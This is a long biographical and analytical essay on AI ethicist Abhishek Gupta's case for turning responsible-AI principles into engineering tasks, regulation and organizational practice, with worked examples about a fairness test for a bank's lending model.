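# Abhishek Gupta's Case for Putting Responsible AI into Practice

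## Abhishek Gupta's career and the meaning of responsible AI

Abhishek Gupta (December 20, 1992 – September 30, 2024) was an engineer and a writer on AI ethics, the field that studies how AI systems affect people and who should be responsible for those effects. In 2018 he founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit, and he worked on AI at Microsoft and later at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. By the time he was writing, companies, governments and universities had published many statements of principles for good AI. Gupta thought people in the field largely agreed on the broad aims, but that the statements would have little effect until someone turned them into engineering tasks, company routines and results that others could check.

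### From software engineer to consultant

Gupta grew up in India and completed a computer science degree at McGill University in Montreal in 2015. Akif (2019) writes in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile for the university's magazine, that Gupta's early interest in AI was commercial. He was building a startup that used deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to predict the outcomes of mental health treatments. In 2017 the United Nations invited him to its AI for Good summit. He told Akif that the discussions there persuaded him that one startup could make only a small difference and that the ethics of AI was the larger crisis.

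His first job after McGill was as a software engineer at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024), an obituary by his colleagues, covers the job in one line and doesn't mention any AI work there. He would at least have seen how a large firm plans and ships software, a process he later wanted ethics to fit into.

Gupta's later argument connects clearly to his work at Microsoft, where he was a machine learning engineer in Commercial Software Engineering (CSE). His team worked on the hardest technical problems of Microsoft's biggest customers, according to his staff biography at BCG. An engineer in that job sees AI projects at other companies as well as his employer's, each with its own data, managers and launch date. Gupta also sat on the CSE Responsible AI Board, the group's ethics review board, so he knew reviews both as a reviewer and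 as a member of a project team.

He was still at Microsoft in October 2021, when he gave the interview in Sivek (2021), *Principal Components*. He said that people on a project deadline cannot search the literature for the state of the art, and that ethics comes second to business objectives. He also said there was too much advice, comparing it to having 25 different diets thrown at you and never starting one because you don't know where to start. He proposed offering fewer, better-chosen options.

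At BCG, where he became Director for Responsible AI, he saw the same projects from a more senior position. He worked with the firm's chief AI ethics officer, advised clients and built responsible AI programs for them. This work is as much about who has the authority to stop a project as about code. Daniel Schiff, who was Responsible AI Lead at JPMorgan Chase in the same period, recalls in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025) that the two helped each other with the organizational side of the job, and he calls these complex positions for ethicists to hold.

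BCG's clients pay for this advice, so from then on Gupta had a professional stake in companies wanting it. He had been making much the same argument since at least 2019, so his opinion did not come from the job. His stake is still a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell such advice.

While holding these posts, he also chaired the Green Software Foundation's standards working group, where he led the development of a specification for measuring the carbon emissions of software. As in his work on AI, he took a widely endorsed value, in this case sustainability, and turned it into a number that companies could compare. He joked to Tech Brew's *Coworking* column that he would describe his job to an outsider as "taming machines and the humans building those machines". He held the BCG post until he died in India, aged 31.

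### The founding of the institute

MAIEI began as a reading group. Through 2017 Gupta ran public meetups in Montreal where people who had done assigned readings argued in small groups, then reconvened to compare notes. Akif counted more than 1,400 participants by March 2019, including high school teachers and doctoral students in AI. Gupta worried that the important debates were happening in private and that public events on AI were mostly lectures.

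Gupta later became impatient with principles, but some of this early work helped to improve a set of them. In November 2017 a first version of the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical guidelines, came out for public comment. Gupta quickly organized seven meetings to go through its seven proposed principles, and his team then wrote a substantial report on the text.

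He launched the institute in May 2018 with Renjie Butalid, who worked at McGill's entrepreneurship center. Gupta told Akif that he started it because he saw interest in AI ethics, "but it was mostly talk and very little action". The institute therefore aimed from the start to make ordinary people competent to argue about AI and to build tools that practitioners could use immediately, such as a checklist for AI in mental health care that Gupta developed with the psychologist Carl Mörch.

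### Four terms and one example

*AI ethics principles* are published statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, meant to guide how people build and use AI. *Responsible AI* is the practice of building and using AI so that it is ethical, safe and inclusive, words Gupta repeatedly uses to describe his own work. Companies also use the term for the function in charge of that practice, which is why it appears in job titles like his at BCG.

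*Operationalizing* a principle means turning it into specific tasks, assigned to specific people, with results that someone can check. An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose a bank is building a model to approve or refuse loans, and its published principles include "be fair". Nobody can carry out that instruction as it stands. To operationalize it, the bank has to settle four things:

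- **A named test.** The team runs the model on the records of past borrowers who repaid, and compares the share of men it would approve with the share of women. The gap may be at most 5 percentage points.
- **An owner.** The lead data scientist runs the test and signs the result.
- **A deadline.** The result is due two weeks before launch, while there is still time to fix the model.
- **A release condition.** If the gap is over 5 points the model does not go live, unless a particular executive approves an exception in writing.

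Say the bank has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 800 in each group repaid, and the model gives these results:

| Past borrowers | Men the model approves | Women the model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid (800 men, 800 women) | 720 (90%) | 640 (80%) |
| Defaulted (200 men, 200 women) | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| All (1,000 men, 1,000 women) | 760 (76%) | 760 (76%) |

The gap among people who repaid is 10 points, so the model fails the test and the team delays the launch. The bottom row shows no gap in overall approval rates, so if the team had compared those instead, it would have released the same model, even though that model turns away reliable women twice as often as reliable men. The instruction to "be fair" doesn't specify which comparison to use. Whoever picks the test therefore decides much of what fairness will mean at that bank, which makes the choice a decision about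 values even though it looks like a technical detail.

A model that passes the test before launch can also fail it later. Gupta told Sivek that the security of machine learning systems is a foundation of AI ethics, because an attacker who adds falsified records to the training data can bring back a bias the team had removed. In the bank's case, someone has to rerun the test whenever the model changes.

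That takes more than one conscientious data scientist. A *responsible AI program* is an organization's policies, staff, reviews, training and tools for responsible AI. At the bank, it would include the rule that every lending model needs such a test, the people who review the results, and the software that computes the gap. It would also include someone with the power to enforce the release condition. Gupta made this point in a keynote at a Harvard Business School conference. According to a colleague's summary, *Abhishek Gupta on AI Ethics at the HBS Tech Conference (Keynote Summary)* (Wright, 2021), he wanted chief ethics officers who can change things, not token appointments. Without such a person, the head of lending can approve a model that doesn't meet the condition while the bank keeps its principle on its website, which critics call ethics-washing.

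### Where he made his case

Gupta's name is on a great deal of text, not all of which he wrote. The largest part is the State of AI Ethics report series. MAIEI published six volumes in his lifetime, in June and October 2020, January, April and July 2021, and February 2022. The web page for the latest edition, Butalid and Wright (2026), *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, links to all six. They are mostly digests in which MAIEI's staff summarized other people's research papers and news articles, sorted them under headings such as privacy or bias, and added commentary and invited essays. The January 2021 volume included a study by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio of how institutions silence Black women's work. The April 2021 volume opened with a long essay by the historian Edward Higgs on the unscientific past of facial analysis.

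These volumes are usually cited as "Gupta et al.", and his BCG biography calls him the author of the series. Both are misleading as guides to his views, because a passage may be his own, a colleague's, or a summary of someone else's paper. The series is good evidence of what he thought practitioners should read, but much weaker evidence of his own position.

The same caution applies to *The AI Ethics Brief*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's newsletter. Gupta often summarized papers for it himself, in language meant for readers with no technical background, and he invited researchers to present their own work. The newsletter continued after his death and reached issue 202 in October 2026.

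His own argument is easiest to find in the essays he wrote alone. In 2021 he published several on Towards Data Science, a site for people who work with data, with titles like "Small steps to *actually* achieving Responsible AI" and "How to build an AI Ethics team at your organization?". That year he also wrote a report to a US government commission, his most systematic proposal. In 2023 and 2024 he turned to generative AI and company policy in Tech Policy Press. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Press* page lists many of the later titles, but mixes them with news stories that only quote him. Interviews are also useful because they give his own words, though lightly edited. Wright's account of the Harvard keynote is secondhand, so it is a less certain guide to his wording.

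Gupta's priorities show in his GitHub profile, atg-abhishek, where he asked for help finding practical cases in which people had applied datasheets for datasets and model cards. A datasheet records how a dataset was collected and what it is fit for, and a model card gives similar information about a trained model. He asked Sivek a more general question: if people in the field describe AI as driven by data, why don't they use data to find out which ethics practices work?

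Gupta's book *Actionable AI Ethics*, which Sivek described as forthcoming in October 2021, was supposed to bring all this together. It seems never to have come out. There is no trace of a published edition, and his colleagues didn't mention it in their obituary three years later. Drafts may exist, but for now anyone who wants Gupta's case has to assemble it from the essays, the 2021 report and the interviews.

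### The reports after Gupta

The series stopped in February 2022, well before Gupta's death. Butalid returned to run the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2024 and revived the series. In *The AI Ethics Brief #172* (2025), the institute committed to publishing a new volume every year. Volume 7, dedicated to Gupta, came out in November 2025 with 48 essays by 58 contributors, according to the institute's press release.

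Like Gupta's work, Volume 7 focuses on practice, but in a different setting. Its subtitle is *A Practitioner's Guide to Community-Centred Solutions*, and Butalid's foreword calls it "less interested in abstract principles" than in what is happening in the field, a preference Butalid attributes to a background in startups. The institute asked contributors for "quiet failures" as well as successes. Gupta had called for the same in 2021, when he told Sivek that the lessons would come from cases where things had not worked. But his typical practitioner was a data scientist or a manager inside a company, whereas the institute had in mind people who were just as likely to be in a classroom, a union hall or a city government. That setting is closer to the meetups of 2017 than to his work at Microsoft or BCG.

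Volume 8, subtitled *Power, Fracture, Resistance*, appeared on November 10, 2026, and moves further in that direction. It has 91 contributors, according to AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), and its main subjects are who holds power over AI and how communities push back. AIhub quotes Butalid, who still asks whether safeguards "work in practice", and also whether the people affected have any real authority to challenge decisions.

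Company practitioners have a smaller place in the finished volume than the editors first planned. In May 2026 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)* (2026), a call for contributors, included a draft chapter called "From Principles to Practice". It was to cover which organizations had built lasting capacity to govern AI and which had turned ethics into paperwork or given it up to save money. The finished volume has no chapter of that name. The closest match, one of seventeen chapters after the introduction, covers governance frameworks and the practitioners building them.

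## Why Gupta thought principles were not enough

Gupta made this argument most fully in a February 2022 interview with the technology news site VentureBeat (2022). He argued that the many sets of AI ethics principles overlap, and that unifying them into one set makes it more abstract, because it has to cover every case. A team with a deadline can't do much with abstract wording, so he thought guidance should be specific to a domain, such as lending or medicine, and come with tools for carrying it out.

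### From many principles to a missed task

In *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, Gupta (2021) noted that the repository of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, already held more than 100 documents. He complained that guidelines often conflicted.

It is less clear how much the principles differ, and Gupta was not consistent about it. In his founder's note to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), he saw "growing convergence on the universal principles for AI ethics". Ten months later he suggested to VentureBeat that the field's failure to agree on a single set of principles might mean it was wrong to look for one.

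According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, guidelines converge on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differ significantly in how they interpret and apply these principles. The agreement weakens Gupta's complaint about the number of documents, since most of them offer roughly the same list, but the differences strengthen his complaint about abstraction, because people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires.

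Gupta gave the example of a team nearing the end of a three-month project. The team has been working on bias in its system but has only abstract principles to guide it. He said that "project pressure, timelines, and deliverables" would then make it incredibly difficult to put any of those principles into practice.

Suppose two of the twelve weeks are left. The team still has to choose which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap to tolerate, and then fix the model. If retraining takes a week, the team has one week to make all those decisions while also finishing features the client expects. It can tell when a feature is finished but not when it has done enough to "avoid bias", so it drops the bias work. If the team had started with a rule as specific as the bank's 5-point limit, it could have run the test in week six and had time to retrain.

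The example shows why people set vague guidance aside to meet a deadline, but they can do the same with specific guidance. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025), a philosophy paper about corporate ethics offices, describes a hypothetical company that requires an ethical review of every AI system before release. When managers worry that a review will cause a delay, they release some systems without one. The rule is as concrete as Gupta could have wanted, but it fails because nobody enforces it in those cases.

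Gupta still thought principles were useful for framing conversations at the broadest level and perhaps for guiding research. He could have added that people also need principles to criticize the tasks that are supposed to carry them out. For instance, the bank's principle of fairness is the reason to object to a test that only compares overall approval rates. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) similarly describes principles as the first and in many ways the easiest step, followed by the harder work of turning them into measurable commitments that guide action.

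### Whether tools were missing

The VentureBeat interview also covered *Putting AI Ethics to Work*, a survey of AI ethics tools. The survey found 169 AI ethics documents, of which 39 (23%) contained concrete tools. It sorted these into impact assessment tools, technical and design tools, and auditing tools.

They also found that people with a stake in these systems, including members of marginalized communities, take too little part in using the tools and their results. They found few tools for external auditing as well, which makes it hard for outsiders to trust a company's claims. In the bank's case, the women the model rejects have no say in which fairness test the bank uses, and a journalist can't rerun the test.

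Tools in general may not have been scarce. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, cite a 2019 review that identified 106 tools and methods. They think there are in one sense already too many, because people lack the time to sort through them and few of the tools have been tested enough to show which work best, and where. In his 2021 summary of their work, Gupta wrote that many tools come without guidance on how to apply them, adapt them or fix them when something goes wrong. So his call for tools makes most sense as a call for fewer tools with better evidence and instructions.

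### Other explanations of the gap

Daniel Schiff, later Gupta's counterpart at JPMorgan Chase, and his co-authors offer five explanations of why principles don't turn into practice. Specific guidance of the kind Gupta wanted would help with some more than others:

| Explanation from Schiff and colleagues | What goes wrong | How far specific guidance helps |
|---|---|---|
| Complex impacts | Engineers look at single products, while many harms come from several systems acting together over time | Little, since its writers can only cover harms they foresee |
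| Many hands | Engineers answer for the product and managers for revenue, so nobody answers for wider effects | A lot, if it names an owner who has authority |
| Disciplinary divide | Engineers define fairness too narrowly, and social scientists propose changes that engineers can't make | Partly, if both groups write it |
| Too many tools | Staff can't tell which tools work or how to use them | A lot, if someone tests and selects the tools |
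| Division of labor | Ethics staff work apart from the people who build the system | Little, unless the company also reorganizes its teams |

Gupta's three-month project adds time pressure, which isn't one of the five. But those five cover problems that his example leaves out. Schiff and colleagues give the case of a facial recognition system for the police. Even if engineers reduce its racial bias by some technical measure, the question remains whether the police should use it at all. A team that works through a list of specific tasks may never consider that question.

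Guidelines can also be specific about the wrong things. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022), written for Gupta's own institute, summarizes a review of 47 AI ethics guidelines. The reviewers found that the guidelines concentrate on a system's technical parts, such as its data and model, and give much less attention to business practices such as investment, marketing and managing staff. Their example is Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, researchers on its ethical AI team, which no fairness test would have detected. The reviewers suggest auditing business models as well as algorithms, which goes further than anything in Gupta's interview.

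Schiff and colleagues propose an impact assessment as a remedy. The company works out whom a system could affect, asks those people about it, and then measures the effects while the system is in use. For example, a developer who suspects that a system will increase air pollution should use an established indicator to check. They admit that guidance is the hardest part, because no table matches each problem to its fix. Gupta welcomed the framework and wanted someone to apply it next, to see whether it would "hold up to empirical scrutiny".

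### Ethics-washing and publishing the method

All of these explanations could be true of companies that mean well. A less charitable explanation is ethics-washing, which Biddle and colleagues define as signaling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. They deliberately leave intentions out of the definition because outsiders can observe only behavior.

Gupta seems to have rarely used the term "ethics-washing." It appears in his 2021 summary, where he relays the paper's warning that companies may take up AI ethics to win customers' trust while minimizing their own accountability. A VentureBeat article by Kyle Wiggers also mentions ethics-washing and quotes Gupta, but the term comes from Wiggers's account of the same research, and the quotation is about design trade-offs.

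Gupta came closest to a remedy in a March 2021 essay on Towards Data Science, "Get transparent about your AI ethics methodology". He recommended that companies publish how they handle AI ethics, to build trust with customers and show that their approach is mature. But an ethics-washing company also wants customers' trust, so publishing distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only if the insincere ones would find it hard to publish the same thing.

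Biddle and colleagues provide a way to check this by asking whether a company's ethics office has power, meaning it can get other departments to do what they otherwise wouldn't. They set three conditions, drawing on a 1971 theory of organizations. The office has to deal with uncertainties that matter to the company, be hard to replace, and be central enough that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work.

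Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is their example of an office that fails. Google announced it in March 2019 to help apply the company's AI principles and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's developers could have ignored.

Biddle and colleagues list questions for investigators in three groups: whether there is a genuine ethics office, whether it has power, and whether it has oversight and the resources to do its job. A published methodology of the sort Gupta wanted can answer many of the questions in the first group. The bank could publish its fairness test, the name of the person who runs it and the 5-point limit. Readers still wouldn't know whether the ethics staff had ever stopped a model. To find out, they would need a record of results,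 including how many models failed the test and how often an executive approved an exception. They would also need to know the office's budget and have some assurance that employees can criticize the company freely.

So Gupta's remedy is incomplete, but it gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer critical questions about them in good faith, and that a refusal is grounds for suspecting ethics-washing, though not proof of it. A published method lets outsiders ask much more precise questions. Biddle and colleagues' framework is still a proposal, and they don't report the results of putting the questions to any company. A company with a good communications department might well give excellent answers whatever its actual practices.

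### Gupta's corporate ties

Gupta was an insider himself. He made most of these arguments while at Microsoft, before he moved to BCG, and his Montreal AI Ethics Institute took corporate support. The institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) has a notice of support with the trademarks of BCG Gamma, BCG's data science and AI unit, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute. Kathryn Hume, then interim head of Borealis AI, wrote the opening remarks for its chapter on discrimination, and the report's web page lists a BCG data scientist, Max Santinelli, as a contributor. So BCG was supporting the institute before it hired Gupta. After Gupta's death, Butalid continued to invite corporate sponsorship.

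There is no sign that sponsors softened the content. The January 2021 volume's study of how institutions silence Black women accused Google of trying to silence Gebru, but this is weak evidence because Google was not one of the two sponsors.

Consulting seems more likely to have influenced him subtly, by shaping which explanations came naturally to him. Everyone in the three-month project means well but lacks time and clear instructions. A consultant can help with that, but would find it much harder to sell a company the idea that it profits from the harm.

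A column that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) reprinted in its July volume shows something similar. Gupta wrote that "not everything has to translate into a tradeoff", and his example of a design that served both users and the business came from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He did also discuss endless scrolling that keeps people looking at ads, and he told teams to write such conflicts down. But he didn't say who should decide when no redesign satisfies both users and the business.

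Gupta wanted binding rules with fines, which is the best evidence that he wasn't a spokesman for his employers. Even that position wasn't entirely against BCG's interests, because consultancies sell help with compliance.

### Regulation as a forcing function

A forcing function is a constraint that makes people do what they would otherwise put off. Gupta's model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. He told VentureBeat that talk about privacy had also been abstract before the law. He thought little in it was new, but it set a timeline, required concrete actions and carried fines. Product teams changed their plans, and companies set up ways to report privacy breaches. In the three-month project, a similar law would set a deadline for the bias work and fines for not doing it, so that the work could compete with the client's features.

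Biddle and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theory of power. They argue that three things can make an ethics office matter: government pressure, pressure from the public or the market, and demands from powerful people such as executives, investors or hard-to-replace workers.

Gupta was right that GDPR changed behavior. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) measured how many outside technology vendors websites used before and after the law took effect. For visitors from the EU, the number soon fell by 15%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted for advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. A deadline alone seems to lose its effect without enforcement.

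Legal deadlines can also move. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring, and the main ones were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A European bank that had planned its fairness work around the original date could now delay it by sixteen months. The postponement doesn't refute Gupta's argument, but it shows that a law works as a forcing function only while companies expect its deadlines to hold.

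Gupta had his own worries about regulation. GDPR reflects a European view of privacy that may not suit other places, and he expected governments to produce a "cacophony" of differing requirements for AI. That would repeat the problem of too many principles, but with penalties attached. He thought it would favor organizations with more resources and drive some companies out of some markets. Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect under GDPR alone. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, although this too had mostly faded by the end of 2018.

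Gupta argued that regulations should come with open-source compliance tools, which anyone can use and inspect for free. As a precedent, he cited Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed group through which large organizations pay for tools that smaller ones use.

Singapore has since come close to this idea. In May 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles, and made it open source a year later, but companies don't have to use it. The EU instead passed the law first, and the technical standards and other support tools were running late. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of those standards and tools.

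## Building responsible AI into engineering work

A law can give a team a deadline and a reason to meet it, but the team still has to know what to do day to day. Gupta addresses this most fully in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), a 26-page report to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. The commission had published recommendations for federal agencies, and the institute held a public workshop on them in September 2020. Gupta signed the report's introduction and was its primary contact, so it is better evidence of his views than the institute's digests.

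The report's readers were government agencies, some of them military, but most of its ideas come from commercial software. Gupta assumed that busy engineers avoid extra steps, so he wanted ethics tasks built into the tools and meetings they already had. The report has four parts: a knowledge exchange, the "Three Ways of Responsible AI", a risk-prioritization matrix, and advice on how much complexity developers should see.

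### The knowledge exchange

The exchange starts with a form in the project management software a team already uses. When the team tries a technique, such as a method for reducing bias in a language model, it records on the form how well the technique worked. The form has tags for the industry and the type of machine learning. It starts short and adds questions as the project advances, so nobody has to fill it all out at once.

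Other teams subscribe to the tags that fit their work and receive a feed of what colleagues have tried, what failed, and who has volunteered to give advice. Practitioners lead discussions of each entry, and if the staff have no experience of how a technology affects people, the agency consults members of the public who do. Teams starting a project can then skip methods that have failed elsewhere.

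All of this depends on people reporting their failures, which Gupta knew they might not do. He told the podcast Data Science Mixer that people generally have an aversion to failure, and he had helped organize a conference workshop where researchers presented negative results. But the 2021 report also recommends that staff evaluations cover responsible AI, informally at first and later as an official criterion, which gives engineers a reason to leave their failures out. Managers could reduce the problem by rewarding people for filing entries, whatever the result.

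The exchange also assumes that many lessons carry over from one domain to another. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 literature review, relays a warning against this assumption, which is known as the portability trap. A bias fix that works on job applications may fail on loan applications, where the data and affected groups differ. The tags help a team find similar cases, but the team still has to test the fix on its own model.

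### The Three Ways of Responsible AI

In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both. The report borrows its "Three Ways" from *The Phoenix Project*, a novel about an IT department. In Gupta's version, colleagues hold each other accountable for improving the whole system, give feedback that is "fast, visible, and accurate", and keep learning and applying what they learn.

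Teams put these three ideas into practice through routines, including feedback templates, regular talks by practitioners, pre-mortems and post-mortems. In a pre-mortem, the team imagines before launch that the project has gone badly and works out how. At the bank with the loan model, someone might suggest that the old records contain very few self-employed women, and the team would add a test for that group. In a post-mortem, the team looks back at a finished project to see which practices helped. Gupta liked post-mortems partly because people in many disciplines already hold them, and he compared pre-mortems to military wargames.

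The report proposes survey questions and software that analyzes posts on internal forums to gauge whether employees are adopting the Three Ways, and it adds a caution about privacy. The forum analysis is probably the weakest measure in the report, because people can write about the practices without following them. Employees who know that software analyzes their posts may also change what they write to get a better result.

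### Ranking the risks

The third part is for teams that find the subject overwhelming. They place each possible harm on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and deal with the worst first. They get the likelihoods from the knowledge exchange and from a database similar to the public catalogs of software vulnerabilities that security teams follow.

The report gives no formula for combining the two axes. A common method is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply. Here are illustrative scores for the bank's model:

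| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model turns away reliable women more often than reliable men | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Rejection letters give applicants the wrong reason | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| An attacker extracts applicants' financial records from the model | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The team would start with the bias, which seems right, and then fix the letters before securing the records, which is probably wrong. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 faulty letters a year and each costs $50 to put right, or $50,000 in total. Suppose also that the theft has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $50 million, for an expected cost of $500,000 a year. The theft is ten times as costly as the letters on average but gets half the score, because the difference between severity scores of 2 and 5 here represents a millionfold difference in cost per event. A simple fix is to require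 a safeguard for every harm with a severity of 5, however unlikely. Gupta's grid allows this because it doesn't require anyone to multiply the scores.

Someone also has to decide whose losses count as severe. The report says the matrix helps managers find the highest risks "to the success of the product", which aren't necessarily the highest risks to the public. If the bank scored the bias by its own losses, it might rate the severity as 2. The bias's total score would then drop to 8, and the faulty letters would rank first.

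### Recovery time and Goodhart's law

All four parts of the report use the same kind of measure to judge success. The main example is mean time to recovery, the average time a team takes to fix a fault, which comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Gupta wanted to apply it to ethical problems. If someone found bias in a language model, for example, the agency would measure how quickly it released a corrected model, updated the people who rely on the model and gave them new guidance.

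Suppose the bank logs three bias incidents in a year and fixes them in 4, 8 and 48 days. The mean time to recovery is (4 + 8 + 48) ÷ 3 = 20 days. If the team never logs the third incident, the mean falls to (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6 days, although customers are worse off. If the team logs all three and adds three trivial incidents that take a day each, the mean falls to 63 ÷ 6 = 10.5 days. If the clock only starts when someone reports a problem, the average leaves out the time a bias went unnoticed, even if that was a year.

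Gupta's Montreal AI Ethics Institute later warned about this kind of behavior in *AI Ethics Brief #152*, a mid-2024 newsletter issue that answered a reader whose colleagues followed policies in letter but not in spirit. The brief cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and said that any responsible AI program with metrics and staff incentives is susceptible. The warning applies to the 2021 report, which proposes both.

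In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) discusses defenses such as keeping some measures secret, randomizing, using several measures together, and settling the exact measure only after the work is done. At the bank, a reviewer from outside the team could rerun the fairness test on randomly chosen models and count the problems nobody logged. The bank could also report the number of incidents and the longest repair time alongside the average. The 48-day repair in the example would then stay visible even if the team padded the log with trivial incidents.

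### Complexity and automatic checks

The last part of the report applies Tesler's law, a design rule that every process has some complexity nobody can remove, so the only choice is who deals with it. Developers who have to choose among all the available ethics tools may choose badly or not at all, but if someone else makes every choice, they lose control over the details they understand best. Gupta proposed using surveys, data on which tools people adopt, and help from design researchers to find a level of choice between these extremes. The result would be a simple default, with more options for teams that need them.

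A default can also hide a decision about values. If the bank's standard tool compared only overall approval rates, it would pass the unfair loan model, and the developer might never learn that another test existed.

The same problem affects an earlier proposal that the report cites as an example of reducing friction. *Green Lighting ML*, a short workshop paper by Gupta and Galinkin (2020), looked at how the people who build a model hand it to the engineers who will run it. Those engineers often don't know the model's weaknesses. Model cards and datasheets are supposed to tell them, but few teams had adopted them. Gupta and Galinkin hypothesized that these documents take too much manual work for too little practical value.

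Software teams already use tools that automatically test each new version of a program and show a green light if it passes. The paper proposes adding security and ethics checks to this process, using existing tools such as MLflow, which manages machine learning projects, and Deon, which generates ethics checklists. The engineer receiving the model could then look for the green light instead of reading a long document.

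A green light is only as reliable as the test behind it, though, and Gupta and Galinkin themselves say that the vulnerabilities in a model are often unknown or difficult to test for. Someone may also tick a box on a checklist without doing the work it describes. The easier a signal is to read, the less likely readers are to ask what it leaves out.

### Ethics teams and small first steps

Gupta advised individual data scientists to start with things that take almost no effort. He told Data Science Mixer that he used templates to give every project the same structure, so that people didn't have to wonder what they had forgotten. He also made a separate Deon checklist for each stage of a project. For one item, a team might have to record which bias techniques it had tried, what results it got and how much accuracy it gave up. The checklists define when ethics work is done, and the team in his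 three-month project had no such definition.

Gupta thought that organizational constraints mattered at least as much as technical ones, and that most failures came from working against a company's existing processes. So he told data scientists to talk to the legal department and to the executive in charge of their business unit. He praised the "Responsible AI Champs" at Microsoft, his employer at the time, who answer colleagues' questions within their own part of the company. The 2021 report recommends such champions too. It also recommends that agencies name the people in charge, set aside a mandatory budget, and begin with a small dedicated team that grows as it shows results.

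Gupta insisted that spreading responsibility requires accountability, because "if everybody's responsible, then nobody's responsible". *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* (Işık and Goswami, 2026), an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives. One financial services company in the article had assigned a named ethics lead to individual projects for the reason Gupta gives, and its teams raised concerns earlier as a result.

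The interviews are less encouraging about champions who do this on top of another job. An AI policy lead said that unless someone works on it full time, "it becomes background noise". Gupta's small team also has to show results before it can grow, which is hard without enough staff to produce them.

### Evidence from practitioners

Nobody seems to have tested Gupta's framework. The 2021 report describes no trial, and Gupta and Galinkin end by saying that someone still has to build a prototype and try it in a few organizations. But researchers have interviewed people who use similar practices, and the interviews support some of his assumptions.

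Interviews with practitioners support Gupta's belief in reducing friction. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had made their companies take responsible AI more seriously. Nine said that easier efforts are far more likely to be adopted, and five said it helped to attach fairness work to a change the company was already making. A data scientist at a financial institution, interviewed for the MIT Sloan article, had a free fairness toolkit that the team never used. It didn't fit into the team's workflow and came with no guidance on when to use it.

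Ease was only one of six motives Wang and colleagues found, and probably not the strongest. All 16 participants mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. An easy task may also be popular because it changes little. One participant said the responsible AI team tries to steer rather than say "stop", but regretted that this rules out radical change. The bank's release condition is a way of saying "stop", so it would meet more resistance than the test itself.

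The same study partly supports the knowledge exchange. Six participants found a list of other companies' public failures useful, and some mentioned the AI Incident Database, which collects such cases. But they used the list to persuade their bosses that the risks were real. Gupta wanted engineers to use shared failures to choose between techniques, which requires far more technical detail than a news story usually contains.

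*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes these pressures before most companies had adopted generative AI. The researchers interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, including employees, academics and consultants, and observed industry workshops. Product teams resisted ethics reviews that came just before a launch, which supports Gupta's view that ethics work should run through the whole project. Some ethics staff were already promoting automated tools to reduce friction. Companies also reorganized their teams so often that ethics staff lost the colleagues they relied on, which would presumably weaken a network of champions too.

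Ali and colleagues also found that managers demanded irrefutable numbers before accepting an ethics recommendation that might hurt other metrics. Gupta's plan to persuade managers with data makes sense in such a company, but the interviewees said good measures of fairness were hard to find. The researchers warned that official toolkits and fixed thresholds could make matters worse, because one measure may not suit every use.

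The most serious challenge to the method is that engineers may lack the power to fix the problems they find. Ruster describes a 2023 study by David Widder and colleagues in which software engineers could identify many ethical problems without checklists or principles but lacked the power to resolve them. Some stayed silent because they feared for their income or their visas. A risk matrix would help these engineers organize the problems, but they still couldn't fix them. Ruster argues more generally that technical tools change a system's settings and processes, while the barriers also lie in incentives, organizational structure and purpose. Gupta's staff evaluations, budgets and named owners address incentives and structure, but his matrix and automatic checks mostly don't.

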